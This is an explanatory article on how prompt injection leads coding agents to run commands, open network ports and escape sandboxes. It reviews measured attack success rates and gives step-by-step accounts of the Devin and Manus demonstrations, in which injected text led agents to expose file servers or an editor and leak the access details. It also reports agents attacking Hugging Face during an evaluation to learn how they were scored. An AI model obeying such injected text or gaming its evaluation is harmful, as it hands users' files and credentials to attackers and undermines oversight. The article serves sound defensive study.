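# How prompt injection makes coding agents open network ports and escape sandboxes

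## How coding agents run commands, open ports and are confined

A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it read and edit files and run commands with little or no supervision. The harness turns the model's output into actions and controls which actions are allowed. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers use them to fix bugs, install projects and test code, often on their own computers, where the agent can access their passwords and keys.

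Much of what a coding agent reads was written by people its user has never met. Prompt injection is text in that material that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In a plain chatbot this usually leads to a bad answer, but a coding agent can run a command on a real computer. The agent may expose a network service to strangers. It may also escape its sandbox, which means changing files or running code outside the technical limit on the files, network addresses and system functions that its commands can reach.

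### One task through the agent loop

A developer might ask a coding agent to install a project, start its development server (a small web server that shows the unfinished site) and check that the front page loads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such a request, and agents generally follow the same basic cycle. The harness first assembles a prompt from descriptions of the available tools, a note about the sandbox, any standing instructions, the current folder and finally the request. The model then returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or write a file. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

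For the request above, the rounds might go like this. The model reads the README, the file that introduces the project, and then runs the installation command given there. The installer prints several screens of output with an error in the middle. The model searches the web for the error, finds a public bug report (an "issue") with a suggested fix, and installs again. It then starts the development server, which prints the address it is listening on. The model fetches the page at that address, finds the expected heading and reports that everything works.

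Strangers may have written something at nearly every one of those steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight widely used coding agents and sorted the ways in:

- Rule files and memory. A rule file sits in the project folder and holds standing instructions for the agent. All eight agents loaded such files into the prompt, seven of them without notifying the user.
- File contents, and also directory listings, so that a file's name can carry the text.
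- Web search results, fetched pages, and material that comes in through Git, the version-control system.
- Tool descriptions, in particular those from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside programs offer extra tools to an agent.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds pull requests (proposed changes to a project), the history of changes, and replies from MCP servers.

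An outsider's text can influence a coding agent long after the agent reads it. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole of the previous one, so that repeated queries take less computation. A sentence from the README that entered in the second round is therefore still in the model's context in the fortieth, when the model chooses how to start the server. The sentence stays there until the conversation grows so long that the harness condenses it.

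### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that this fix cannot be applied to language models. The user's request, the README and the installer's output reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

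Harnesses label each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far these labels register inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activations alone. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The labels made almost no difference for passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, which registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. In another test, they reworded injected text that imitated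 a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. This second test is better evidence about cause because the researchers changed only the wording.

Models refuse many injections, but the number depends heavily on the model and the attack. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of this resistance comes from remembering familiar attacks rather than recognizing where the text came from. If they are right, more training against known attacks will keep helping but won't stop new phrasings from getting through.

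A coding agent that follows injected instructions is a confused deputy, an older security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The agent can read the user's keys, edit the project and run commands. Someone who writes a bug report cannot do these things on the user's machine, but can get the agent to do them if the model follows instructions in the report. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that this fix exists for them. He advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and constraining the tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

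Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, describes a sequence of prompt injection, confused deputy and automatic tool invocation. In the last step, the harness performs the action without a person approving it first.

The attacker controls only some text that the agent reads. They have no account on the machine, no stolen password and no direct way to contact the agent, so they must wait for the agent or its user to fetch the text. Lee and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker who controls files in the workspace, the project folder in which the agent is allowed to write. The owner of a hostile repository has that control, and could also put harmful code in the project and hope that someone runs it, a danger that existed long before language models. With prompt injection, people who can only write a comment pose this danger too. Agents have also left their test environments without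 any injected text. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-model host Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed the attack mainly to the agents' attempts to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Who can reach an open port

The development server in the example has to listen on a port and an address. A port is a numbered endpoint at which a program accepts network connections. Every computer has the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which normally only programs on the same machine can reach. It usually has another address on the home or office network, and a rented cloud server often has a public one as well. A server can listen on one of these addresses, or on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses at once by using 0.0.0.0.

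A single option often determines whether a development server is private or public. Vite's *Server Options* lists localhost as the default for that popular server, and one setting makes it listen on every address, including public ones. Defaults vary, even within one product. For Rsbuild, a comparable tool, the version 2 page *server.host* lists localhost, while *host*, from a preview copy of the documentation, lists 0.0.0.0. An agent that starts a server with the default settings may not have chosen who can reach it.

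| How the server is open | Who can reach it | What a firewall or home router changes |
|---|---|---|
| Listening on 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same machine | Nothing, since no outside traffic arrives |
| Listening on 0.0.0.0 | Any device that can reach one of the machine's addresses | A home router normally stops connections from the internet but not from the same network; a firewall on the machine can stop both |
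| Published from a container with no address given | The same devices as for 0.0.0.0 on the host | The router still helps; a firewall on the machine may not, because Docker adds its own rules |
| Behind a tunnel | Anyone on the internet who has the relay's address, unless the relay asks for a login | Usually nothing, because the connection goes outward |

The host is the computer that runs the agent or its sandbox, including everything on it outside the sandbox. A home router shares one public address among many devices and has no device to pass an unexpected connection from the internet to. This protects a laptop at home from most of the internet, even if the laptop runs a server on 0.0.0.0, but it doesn't protect the laptop from other people on a café or office network. A cloud server with a public address has no such router in front of it and is protected only by whatever firewall its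 owner or provider has set up.

Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that Docker blocks outside access to a container's ports until a person or agent publishes them, which means mapping a port on the host to a port in the container. If they don't specify a host address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses, which Docker describes as insecure by default. Specifying 127.0.0.1 restricts access to the host, although before version 28.0.0 other machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port.

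A tunnel is an outgoing connection to a relay that lets outsiders reach a port otherwise closed to them. A program on the developer's machine connects to the relay, which assigns a web address and sends visitors' traffic back through the open connection. The server can stay on the loopback address. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished work to a colleague, and some agents have a built-in tool for publishing a port; Rehberger lists one in Devin, a cloud-based agent.

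### Kinds of sandbox

The simplest protection is to ask the user before each tool call, usually with an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. NVIDIA points to two weaknesses. First, people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. Second, the harness can check only the command as the model wrote it, not what other programs do once the command starts them, so an attacker can use a permitted tool to run a forbidden one. A sandbox works at a lower level than the harness and also restricts the programs that the command starts.

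**Operating-system rules.** The lightest kind of sandbox runs each command as a normal process and has the operating system refuse certain actions. On macOS, sandboxes use the built-in Seatbelt. On Linux, they commonly use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file system, with most of it read-only or absent, and can also block network access. Landlock is a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that lets a program without administrator rights restrict its own file access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp, which filters a program's requests to the kernel, to block the network. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, Codex now uses Landlock as a backup on machines without bubblewrap. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows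 that Codex enforces the same policy through different mechanisms on each operating system.

These rules also apply to any script or program that the command starts, as Anthropic notes of Claude Code's sandbox, but not to the whole agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, that sandbox is off by default and does not cover file-editing tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments). Codex likewise leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits.

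**Containers.** A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own files and network addresses. The developer chooses which host folders are visible inside it. The whole agent can run in a container, which puts its file tools, hooks and MCP servers under the same limits as its commands. However, a flaw in the shared kernel affects both the container and the host, and a container with access to the host's Docker control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands, effectively has access to the host.

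**MicroVMs.** A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtualisation layer to reach the host. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code, and NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not list it as a mandatory control. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in microVMs, each with its own copy of Docker, so an agent can build containers without using the host's copy. A microVM does not prevent misuse of access the user grants on purpose. An agent that can write to the project folder can plant code there for the developer to run later, and an agent that can reach the internet can send out whatever it can read.

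### Limits on files, outgoing connections and incoming connections

The term "sandboxed" covers at least three properties of an agent, though people often use it as if there were only one. A product can enforce one strictly and another loosely.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but it can read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user excludes them. Anthropic also blocks writes to settings, hooks and similar files inside the project folder, because the harness later reads them outside the sandbox, and a command that could edit them could make its own code run there. NVIDIA makes blocking such writes mandatory for the same reason.

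Coding agents usually restrict outgoing connections with a network allowlist, which lists the only outside hosts a sandboxed process may connect to. Claude Code sends traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against the list. On Linux, sandboxed commands have no other route to the network. OpenAI's Codex is stricter when it runs on the user's own machine, because its default mode blocks network access unless the user enables it. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a setup between these two, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

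Incoming connections get less attention, and an allowlist of outside hosts does not restrict them. Claude Code's sandbox works differently on Linux and Mac. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private localhost. It can open a port and connect to servers it started, but it cannot connect directly to servers on the host. On a Mac, sandboxed commands cannot listen on ports until the user changes a setting. They can then listen on any address, including ones that other machines can reach, and connect to every service on the Mac's localhost. Anthropic warns that a command could then use a localhost service that has no password, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox.

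The limits also depend on each other. If the list of allowed outgoing destinations includes a tunnel relay, a private localhost no longer keeps outsiders from reaching a server, because the tunnel program can run in the same command as the server. If the file limit lets a command edit the harness's settings, the command can turn off the network limit for the next run.

Ordinary work conflicts with all three. In the example task, the agent starts a server inside the Linux sandbox, where neither the developer's browser nor the agent's next command can reach it. The quick fix is to exempt the server's command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with the user's full access to files and the network.

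## How often injected text gets a command run

Injected text has to get the agent to run a command or write a file before it can open a port or change a file outside the sandbox. Researchers report success rates for this step from 0 to about 85 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in test setup, especially where they planted the text and how much they refined its wording.

### Complete attacks on eight agents

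In *Takedown*, Lee and colleagues looked for entry points and complete attacks in eight coding agents. A complete attack starts with text from outside and ends with the attacker running any command or stealing files from anywhere on the machine, without the user approving anything. All eight agents had at least one entry point. The researchers ran commands of their choice in five agents and stole files in four.

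To find these attacks, the researchers intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, sent requests that exercised each tool, and read or reverse-engineered the code. Two of the agents ran partly on their vendors' servers, where the researchers could only observe behaviour. They withheld the products' names because vendors were still handling the reports.

In one attack, the user had the agent fetch a web page that contained injected text. The agent needed approval to run commands but not to edit files in the workspace, and its approval setting was stored in a workspace file. The injected text got the model to turn approval off and then run a command. Either design choice would have been tolerable without the other. The fix is to store such settings where the agent can't write, or to require approval for changes to them, which is why Anthropic blocks writes to settings files in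 Claude Code's sandbox.

Stealing files also took two permissions. In one case, the agent could read files outside the workspace without asking and could draw diagrams that loaded images from the web. A web address can carry data, so requesting an image can also send a password to whoever runs the server. The injected text arrived in a public bug report.

Lee and colleagues reported 15 security issues. Vendors fixed two and assigned them CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. They dismissed some other reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the attack by having the agent fetch the text. That is a weak reason to leave a flaw in place, because people use these agents partly to fetch web pages and bug reports.

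The five and the four are counts of agents. They show that a determined person could build a working attack on most of these products in 2025, but Lee and colleagues do not report what share of attempts would succeed.

### The 83.4 percent for Cursor

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely repeated success rate of 83.4 percent for the code editor Cursor. The researchers tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 injected texts, each describing one action an intruder might want, such as creating a user account or searching for stored keys. The actions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once inside a computer.

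The researchers planted each text in a rule file from a popular public collection, where many developers get theirs. For each run, they opened a fresh copy of the editor on a real open-source project, asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules, and recorded its commands for up to three minutes. They switched off approval so the agent could run commands without asking a person. They ran each combination once, for a total of 2,826 runs.

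Cursor was in "Auto" mode for the 83.4 percent. The name refers to the automatic choice of a language model and has nothing to do with automatic approval of commands. On the same TypeScript project, the other combinations did better:

| Editor and model | Runs in which the agent carried out the planted action |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% (76.8% in the paper's text) |
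| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors, the rates at which injected text got a command run differ by more than 30 percentage points. With 314 texts, chance alone would move a rate by about five points either way, so the editor evidently has a large effect. A rate measured in one editor is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate in another. Across five projects, the rate for Cursor's Auto mode ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent.

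Liu and colleagues used a program to compare the commands the agent ran with the one they wanted it to run, and they counted a partial match as a success. Two of the researchers then checked 339 runs by hand and found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1 percent accuracy. They also found that 89.6 percent of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share also holds for Cursor's Auto mode, the agent completed the action in about three quarters of runs.

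The actions also vary widely in how suspicious they look. One harmless-looking instruction was to list the machine's environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. A developer might well request that while debugging. On average across the five projects, Cursor's Auto mode followed 91.1 percent of the instructions to explore the machine and 55.6 percent of those to send data out.

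A rule file is a good place for an attacker to inject text because agents are meant to obey it. The standard request in this experiment mentioned the rule file, but the attack did not depend on that mention. With 20 of the texts, the attack succeeded 15 times under the standard request and 18 or 19 times under requests that did not mention the rules. The wording of the injected text had a much larger effect, with five versions succeeding 15, 17, 0, 1 and 19 times out of 20.

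Liu and colleagues also examined whether switching approval back on would help. They changed the injected text to make the agent put the harmful commands into the project's own code, where they would run when the developer next started the program. The agent did so in 277 of 314 runs, or 88.2 percent. This figure counts code written rather than commands run, so it isn't directly comparable with the 83.4 percent. Still, command approval gives little protection here, because a developer who starts their own program expects it to run.

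Both editors have changed since, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table. The figures describe products of mid-2025.

### Planted error reports

Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published a higher figure in June 2026 for a weaker attacker. Its attack used Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from websites and apps. Sentry has to accept reports from software running on strangers' devices, so an outsider can send a false one. Many developers connect Sentry to their coding agent through an MCP server and ask the agent to fix the reported errors. The agent then reads the false report along with the real ones.

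Tenet's reports contained what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error, including a command. According to The Hacker News (2026), Tenet tested the attack on more than 100 organisations and got its code to run 85 percent of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the agents included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that they ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

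The number of trials behind the 85 percent success rate is unclear. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the false reports. If that is the number of successes, there were at least 118 or so attempts. If 100 is the number of targets, about 85 acted on the reports. The published accounts also do not give a rate for each agent or model, or the number of times Tenet tried each target, and nobody independent has repeated the test. The 85 percent figure deserves some caution because Tenet sells a product against this problem.

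Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept a false report, but the attack works only where someone has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet's claim that existing security tools have nothing to detect, because every step is authorised, also seems too strong. A sandbox with a short network allowlist could stop the agent from downloading the attacker's code even if no tool detected the attack.

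Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the weakness was real but didn't change the underlying design, saying that no technical defence was possible. Sentry has a point, since it can't know which sentences in an error report a language model will obey. It did add a filter for one specific string, which blocks copies of Tenet's test but not other wordings.

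### Why the rates are not comparable

Ye and colleagues found both much lower and much higher rates in one experiment. They gave an agent access to a command line and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing injected text. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Ordinary injected text succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts with every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. A stronger kind of injected text raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent across all the models, with the same task and measure of success.

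| Experiment | Where the text was | Attempts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Web pages, file names, bug reports | Attacks built for each agent | Commands run, or files stolen, without approval | 5 of 8 agents for commands, 4 of 8 for files |
| Liu and colleagues | Rule files | 314 texts, once each per combination | A command at least partly matching the planted action | 41.1 to 84.1% |
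| Ye and colleagues | A web page | 100 attacks | Secrets uploaded | 0 to 26% with ordinary text, 56 to 70% with stronger text |
| Tenet | Sentry error reports | Unclear, over 100 organisations | Tenet's code ran | 85% |

The experiments in the table also used different models, wordings and goals, so the last column can't be used to rank agents or to conclude that web pages are safer than rule files. For example, uploading a file of secrets is more suspicious than most of what Liu and colleagues asked for.

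The largest difference is between fixed and adaptive attackers. Liu and colleagues wrote their texts in advance and did not revise them when an agent resisted. A real attacker can install the same product, see which wordings fail and keep the ones that work. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which people attacking by hand routinely reached a 100 percent success rate against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. An agent that resists every text in a fixed set can therefore still fail almost every time against an attacker who has a few hours to revise the wording.

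The reported success rate also depends on how many attempts testers allow. Testers who try each goal once and succeed in 2 percent of cases may report 2 percent. If they allow 50 attempts at each goal and count any success, they could report well over half for the same model. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one is being reported.

The same difficulties arise when comparing these results with the system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks at release) of a newer model, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. A low rate for coding tasks in a system card would apply only to the attacks the developer tried. To compare it with the 83.4 percent, a reader would need to know whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts they had, and whether the developer tested the model alone or with the extra filters in its own product. A customer who uses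 the model in another company's harness may not get those filters.

### Automatic approval

By default, six of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues examined asked a person before running any command that wasn't on an allowlist. Many developers find this tedious and switch it off, and Liu and colleagues tested agents in that setting. Automatic approval is a compromise in which a classifier, usually a language model, checks each command and sends only those it classifies as risky to a person.

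Three of the eight agents offered some form of this, and one used it by default. In that agent, the model that requested a command also stated whether the command needed approval. Lee and colleagues found that injected text could influence both the request and that statement, so the agent ran their command without asking anyone.

It is better to have a separate classifier, which does not read the outsider's text, decide whether to run a command. The text then can't influence the classifier directly, so the attacker has to make a harmful command look harmless. But a short, ordinary command can start a long script. A classifier that hasn't read the script has little information to judge the command by, and reading it exposes the classifier to injected text again.

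The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reported a demonstration in July 2026 in which code ran with automatic approval switched on, and Johann Rehberger reported another in August. Both are evidence that this kind of approval can fail, but they don't establish how often it does, so they can't be added to the rates above.

Rehberger's case does not seem to meet the definition of prompt injection, because the model was carrying out the user's task rather than a stranger's instruction. Someone had arranged the environment to mislead it, and an ordinary step of the work ran the attacker's code. A human developer could fall for the same thing. This affects which defences are useful. Training a model to ignore instructions in what it reads would not help if there was no instruction, and a test that counts obeyed instructions would miss the case. The result is the same for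 the computer's owner, though, and a sandbox limits the damage either way.

An imperfect classifier can still help a great deal. Suppose a model follows 2 percent of hostile texts and the classifier lets through one in ten of the resulting commands. Then 0.2 percent of the texts succeed, if the two failures are unrelated. They may well be related, since a command that resembles normal work is more likely to get past both the model and the classifier. This is one reason to add checks that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as fixed rules about which tool calls an agent may make. The designs CapScope and Airlock develop this approach further.

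### Repeated exposure

An agent that reads hundreds of pages a week gives attackers many chances. If each hostile text succeeds with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that a text fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n texts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 percent and n is 100, the chance that at least one text succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 69 texts, it is about 50 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 9.5 percent for 100 texts and 63 percent for 1,000. At the 0.2 percent from the classifier example, it is about 18 percent for 100 texts.

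Here n counts only hostile texts, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. The experiments above estimate p, but not how many hostile texts an agent reads in normal use. An agent used only on a company's own code may go a year without reading one, while an agent that sorts public bug reports for a popular project could read several in a day if attackers target the project.

The outcomes are often not independent either. In an extreme case, a model always follows one injected text in 100 and always ignores the other 99. The average success rate is 1 percent, and an agent that reads 100 different texts, drawn at random from a large supply, still has about a 63 percent chance of following at least one. But if an attacker copies one randomly drawn text into 100 places, the chance stays at 1 percent, because the agent follows either every copy or none.

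Real models lie between these extremes. In 1,000 further attempts to get an agent to send out data, Ye and colleagues grouped the attacks by how strongly the model's internal activations confused the injected text with text from a more trusted source. The success rate rose from 2 percent in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest. If half of all hostile texts succeeded 2 percent of the time and the other half 70 percent, the average would be 36 percent, and the formula would give a 59 percent chance that an agent obeys a text at least once in two readings. The correct figure for two readings of the same text would be about 47 percent, because a second reading of a weak text adds very little.

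If an attacker rewrites the text after each failure, p rises with every attempt, and a calculation based on the first attempt comes out too low rather than too high. An update to the model or the harness can also lower p for every injected text the agent has not yet read.

Outcomes for different users are also dependent, because people with the same agent, model and settings tend to be vulnerable to the same wording. Tenet points out that an attacker could send one false report to thousands of projects. With 1,000 users and an average p of 1 percent, the expected number of victims is ten whether or not the outcomes are independent. Nearly every such campaign would have between a few and twenty victims if outcomes were independent, but if they were closely linked, most campaigns would have none and an occasional one would affect almost everyone.

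## Devin and Manus, two agents with a tool that publishes a port

When an agent follows injected text, an attacker still needs a way to reach its machine from outside. Some cloud-based agents have a tool that publishes a port on their machine so that users can see the websites the agent builds. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks on two of these agents, Devin and Manus, on his blog Embrace The Red. In both demonstrations, injected text got the agent to publish a service and send the attacker the details needed to reach it.

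### Devin's file server

Devin is Cognition's coding agent. It works on a virtual machine that Cognition hosts, and users can give it a task through Slack and then leave it alone. When Devin builds a website, the site's server runs on that remote machine, where the user's browser can't normally reach it. Devin's expose_port tool makes a local port reachable from the internet and returns a public web address.

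Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* quotes the tool's description from Devin's system prompt, the instructions that Cognition puts before the user's request. The tool was meant to let users test a site and give feedback if they didn't want to use Devin's built-in browser. In the description, Cognition also told Devin to make sure that published apps did not access other services on the machine. Cognition had evidently considered the risk of exposing too much, but it relied on the model to prevent this, and injected text can get a model to ignore such an instruction. Rehberger found no approval step and no limit on who could connect.

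In the demonstration, Devin opened a web page during its research and followed the text injected there. It started a web server for the machine's files on a local port, then called expose_port and received a public address. The attacker did not yet know this address, so Rehberger had Devin send it out through the URL of an image in the chat window, a kind of leak that Lee and colleagues also used. He could then browse the files over the internet.

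Devin refused at first but complied when Rehberger revised the request by splitting it into stages, which made the harmful purpose less obvious. In his December 2025 slides, Rehberger reported that Devin often refused the undivided request but consistently followed the divided one. He gave no counts, so this can't be compared with the success rates in the experiments above. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a product profile by the security company Adversa AI, exaggerates in describing Devin as following hostile web content without resistance.

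Splitting the request probably worked because each part resembles normal development. Developers routinely start web servers, and Cognition provided a tool for publishing them. The harm came from serving private files at a public address and giving that address to a stranger.

The attacker did not need an open port to steal secrets from Devin. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes Devin sending them out through its command line, its browser and images in the chat. With a published file server, the agent only has to send out a short address. The attacker can look through the files and choose what to copy without going through the model again. A filter that searches outgoing messages for passwords would not find one in the address.

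### Manus's code editor

Manus is a general-purpose agent from the startup Butterfly Effect that can also write and run code. Like Devin, it works on a machine in the cloud, and its tool for publishing a port is called deploy_expose_port. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an attack that began when the user asked for a summary of a PDF file with injected text at the end.

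Devin had to start a file server, but Manus's machine was already running VS Code Server, a version of Microsoft's code editor that people use through a web browser. The editor can change files as well as display them, and it includes a terminal for running commands. Someone who got in through its published port could therefore install programs, change the agent's work or use the machine for other purposes. Rehberger described this as full control.

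The public address led only to a login page, so the attacker also needed the editor's password. Manus stored that password in a configuration file on the same machine, where the agent could read it. The injected text got Manus to publish the port, look up the password and open a URL on the attacker's server that contained both the public address and the password. Rehberger then logged in from outside.

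The password would have stopped a stranger who found the address by chance. It failed here because the agent could read it and send it out. To fix this, Manus could keep the password where the agent can't read it, or shut down the editor when nobody needs it.

The two attacks had different results because they published different services. An agent that can start a file server can usually start a more powerful service too. Rehberger also took control of Devin's machine without using expose_port. In the test described in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, injected text led Devin to download and run a remote-control program.

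### What was at risk on the vendor's machine

Neither attack gave access to the user's own computer. This is an advantage of a hosted agent, since the user's personal files and saved passwords stay elsewhere. But the user or employer has to put the material the agent needs on the vendor's machine.

A coding agent has access to source code and often to secrets. Cognition provides a store for passwords and keys, which Devin receives as environment variables while it works. In one test that Embrace The Red describes, Devin read a malicious GitHub issue and pasted access tokens for Slack and the project tracker Jira into an outside website. According to Adversa AI, Devin hides secrets in the chat display but does not filter them from commands or web requests.

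The damage can spread beyond the machine through connected accounts. Devin users can log in to web apps once and save the browser profile so that later sessions start logged in, according to Cognition's *Devin browser authentication*. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* reports that Manus can connect to Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and the payment service Stripe. An attacker who controls the agent may be able to use such accounts without learning their passwords. The damage then depends on what the user allowed the agent to do in each account.

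If the customer has connected the agent's machine to a company network, the attacker may also reach other computers there. Rehberger advised Cognition to warn customers not to do this. An attacker with full control can also use the machine's computing time to run unrelated programs, whose traffic appears to come from the vendor.

Hosted machines are usually temporary, which limits how long an attacker can use a published port, but stolen keys work until they expire or someone revokes them. Although Devin tended to stop Rehberger's remote-control program soon after starting it, Rehberger found that a few milliseconds were enough to copy secrets.

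A virtual machine alone therefore isn't enough. A year later, Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing connections and keeping credentials away from them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Devin and Manus already ran on separate machines, but Devin had unrestricted internet access by default and Manus could open any website. Both could also read credentials useful to an attacker.

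### What the companies changed

Rehberger reported the Devin flaws to Cognition on 6 April 2025. Cognition had a page for such reports, *Report a Security Vulnerability*, and acknowledged his report within days. It did not answer his later questions about a fix, and he published his findings more than 120 days after reporting them. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates the post about expose_port to 8 August.

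Rehberger reported the flaws to Manus on 1 June 2025 through its support email, the only contact he could find. They exchanged further messages, but he could not find out whether Manus would fix the flaws. His December slides list fix dates for flaws in several other coding agents, including a flaw that Anthropic fixed in 11 days, but none for Devin.

Cognition had already dealt with a similar flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56083* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Devin before 12 December 2024 that let anyone who found the web address of a session's code editor change the code there. A customer could reveal the address by posting a screenshot. INCIBE lists the flaw's CVSS severity score as 8.1 out of 10. According to Adversa AI, Cognition fixed it by requiring authentication as well as the address. Yet about four months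 later, Rehberger reported that expose_port created links that worked for anyone who had the address.

Cognition has since added controls that would interfere with parts of the attack. *Security profiles* describes restrictions that an administrator can apply to Devin's sessions, including a network allowlist that covers commands, browsing and scripts. Devin can ask to reach a destination that isn't on the list, and a person approves or refuses. An administrator can also make a profile mandatory, so that approvals during a session can't go beyond it. But sessions run unrestricted unless someone sets up a profile for them.

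On 11 November 2026, Cognition (2026) added an option that blocks images from other sites until the user clicks on them. This would stop Rehberger from receiving the public address through an image, unless the user clicked on it. Cognition's *AI Guardrails* describes another option, which screens user messages and pull request comments for prompt injection. Rehberger's text was on a web page that Devin opened itself, so this screening would not have caught it.

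It is unclear whether expose_port still works as it did in 2025. Cognition's release notes from late September to mid-November 2026 list no change to it. Adversa AI describes it as running without approval, but cites Rehberger's original post rather than a new test. Devin still lets users preview the sites it builds, and in October 2026 Cognition began posting preview links in Slack and made previews restart the servers of a sleeping session. If outsiders can open these links without logging in, a leaked link could keep working longer than before.

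The evidence for Manus is also second-hand. Adversa AI lists deploy_expose_port as running without approval, again based on Rehberger's work. It also cites later research in which the security company Aurascape used injected text to take over Manus's machine and steal data from Gmail. That research suggests Manus remained vulnerable to prompt injection, but does not show whether the port tool has changed.

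### Testing the remedies

The table shows how three of the defenses Rehberger proposed, along with a login requirement for the published link, would apply to both cases.

| Remedy | Devin's file server | Manus's code editor | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval outside the chat | Stops the attack if the user refuses | Stops the attack if the user refuses | The agent sends secrets out directly |
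| Only listed addresses can connect | Stops an attacker at any other address | Stops an attacker at any other address, even with the password | The agent sends secrets out directly |
| Login with the user's vendor account | Stops an attacker who has only the link | Stops an attacker who has only the link and the editor's password | The agent sends secrets out directly |
| Closing the leak channels | Works only if every channel is closed | Works only if every channel is closed | Someone finds the link another way, such as in a screenshot |

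With **approval outside the chat**, the harness holds the tool call until the user approves it through something the model cannot control, such as a separate dialog box. Rehberger recommended this to Cognition because approval in the chat still depends on the model, which may not request it or may mistake injected text for the user's consent.

Asking the user for approval would have worked well in the Manus demonstration, because someone who wants a summary of a PDF has no reason to publish a port. It would be less reliable when a developer expects a preview. A request that gives only a port number looks the same for a new website and for a folder of private files, so the request should also name the program and the files being served. The approval fatigue that NVIDIA describes should matter less here than for ordinary commands, because agents need to publish ports much less often.

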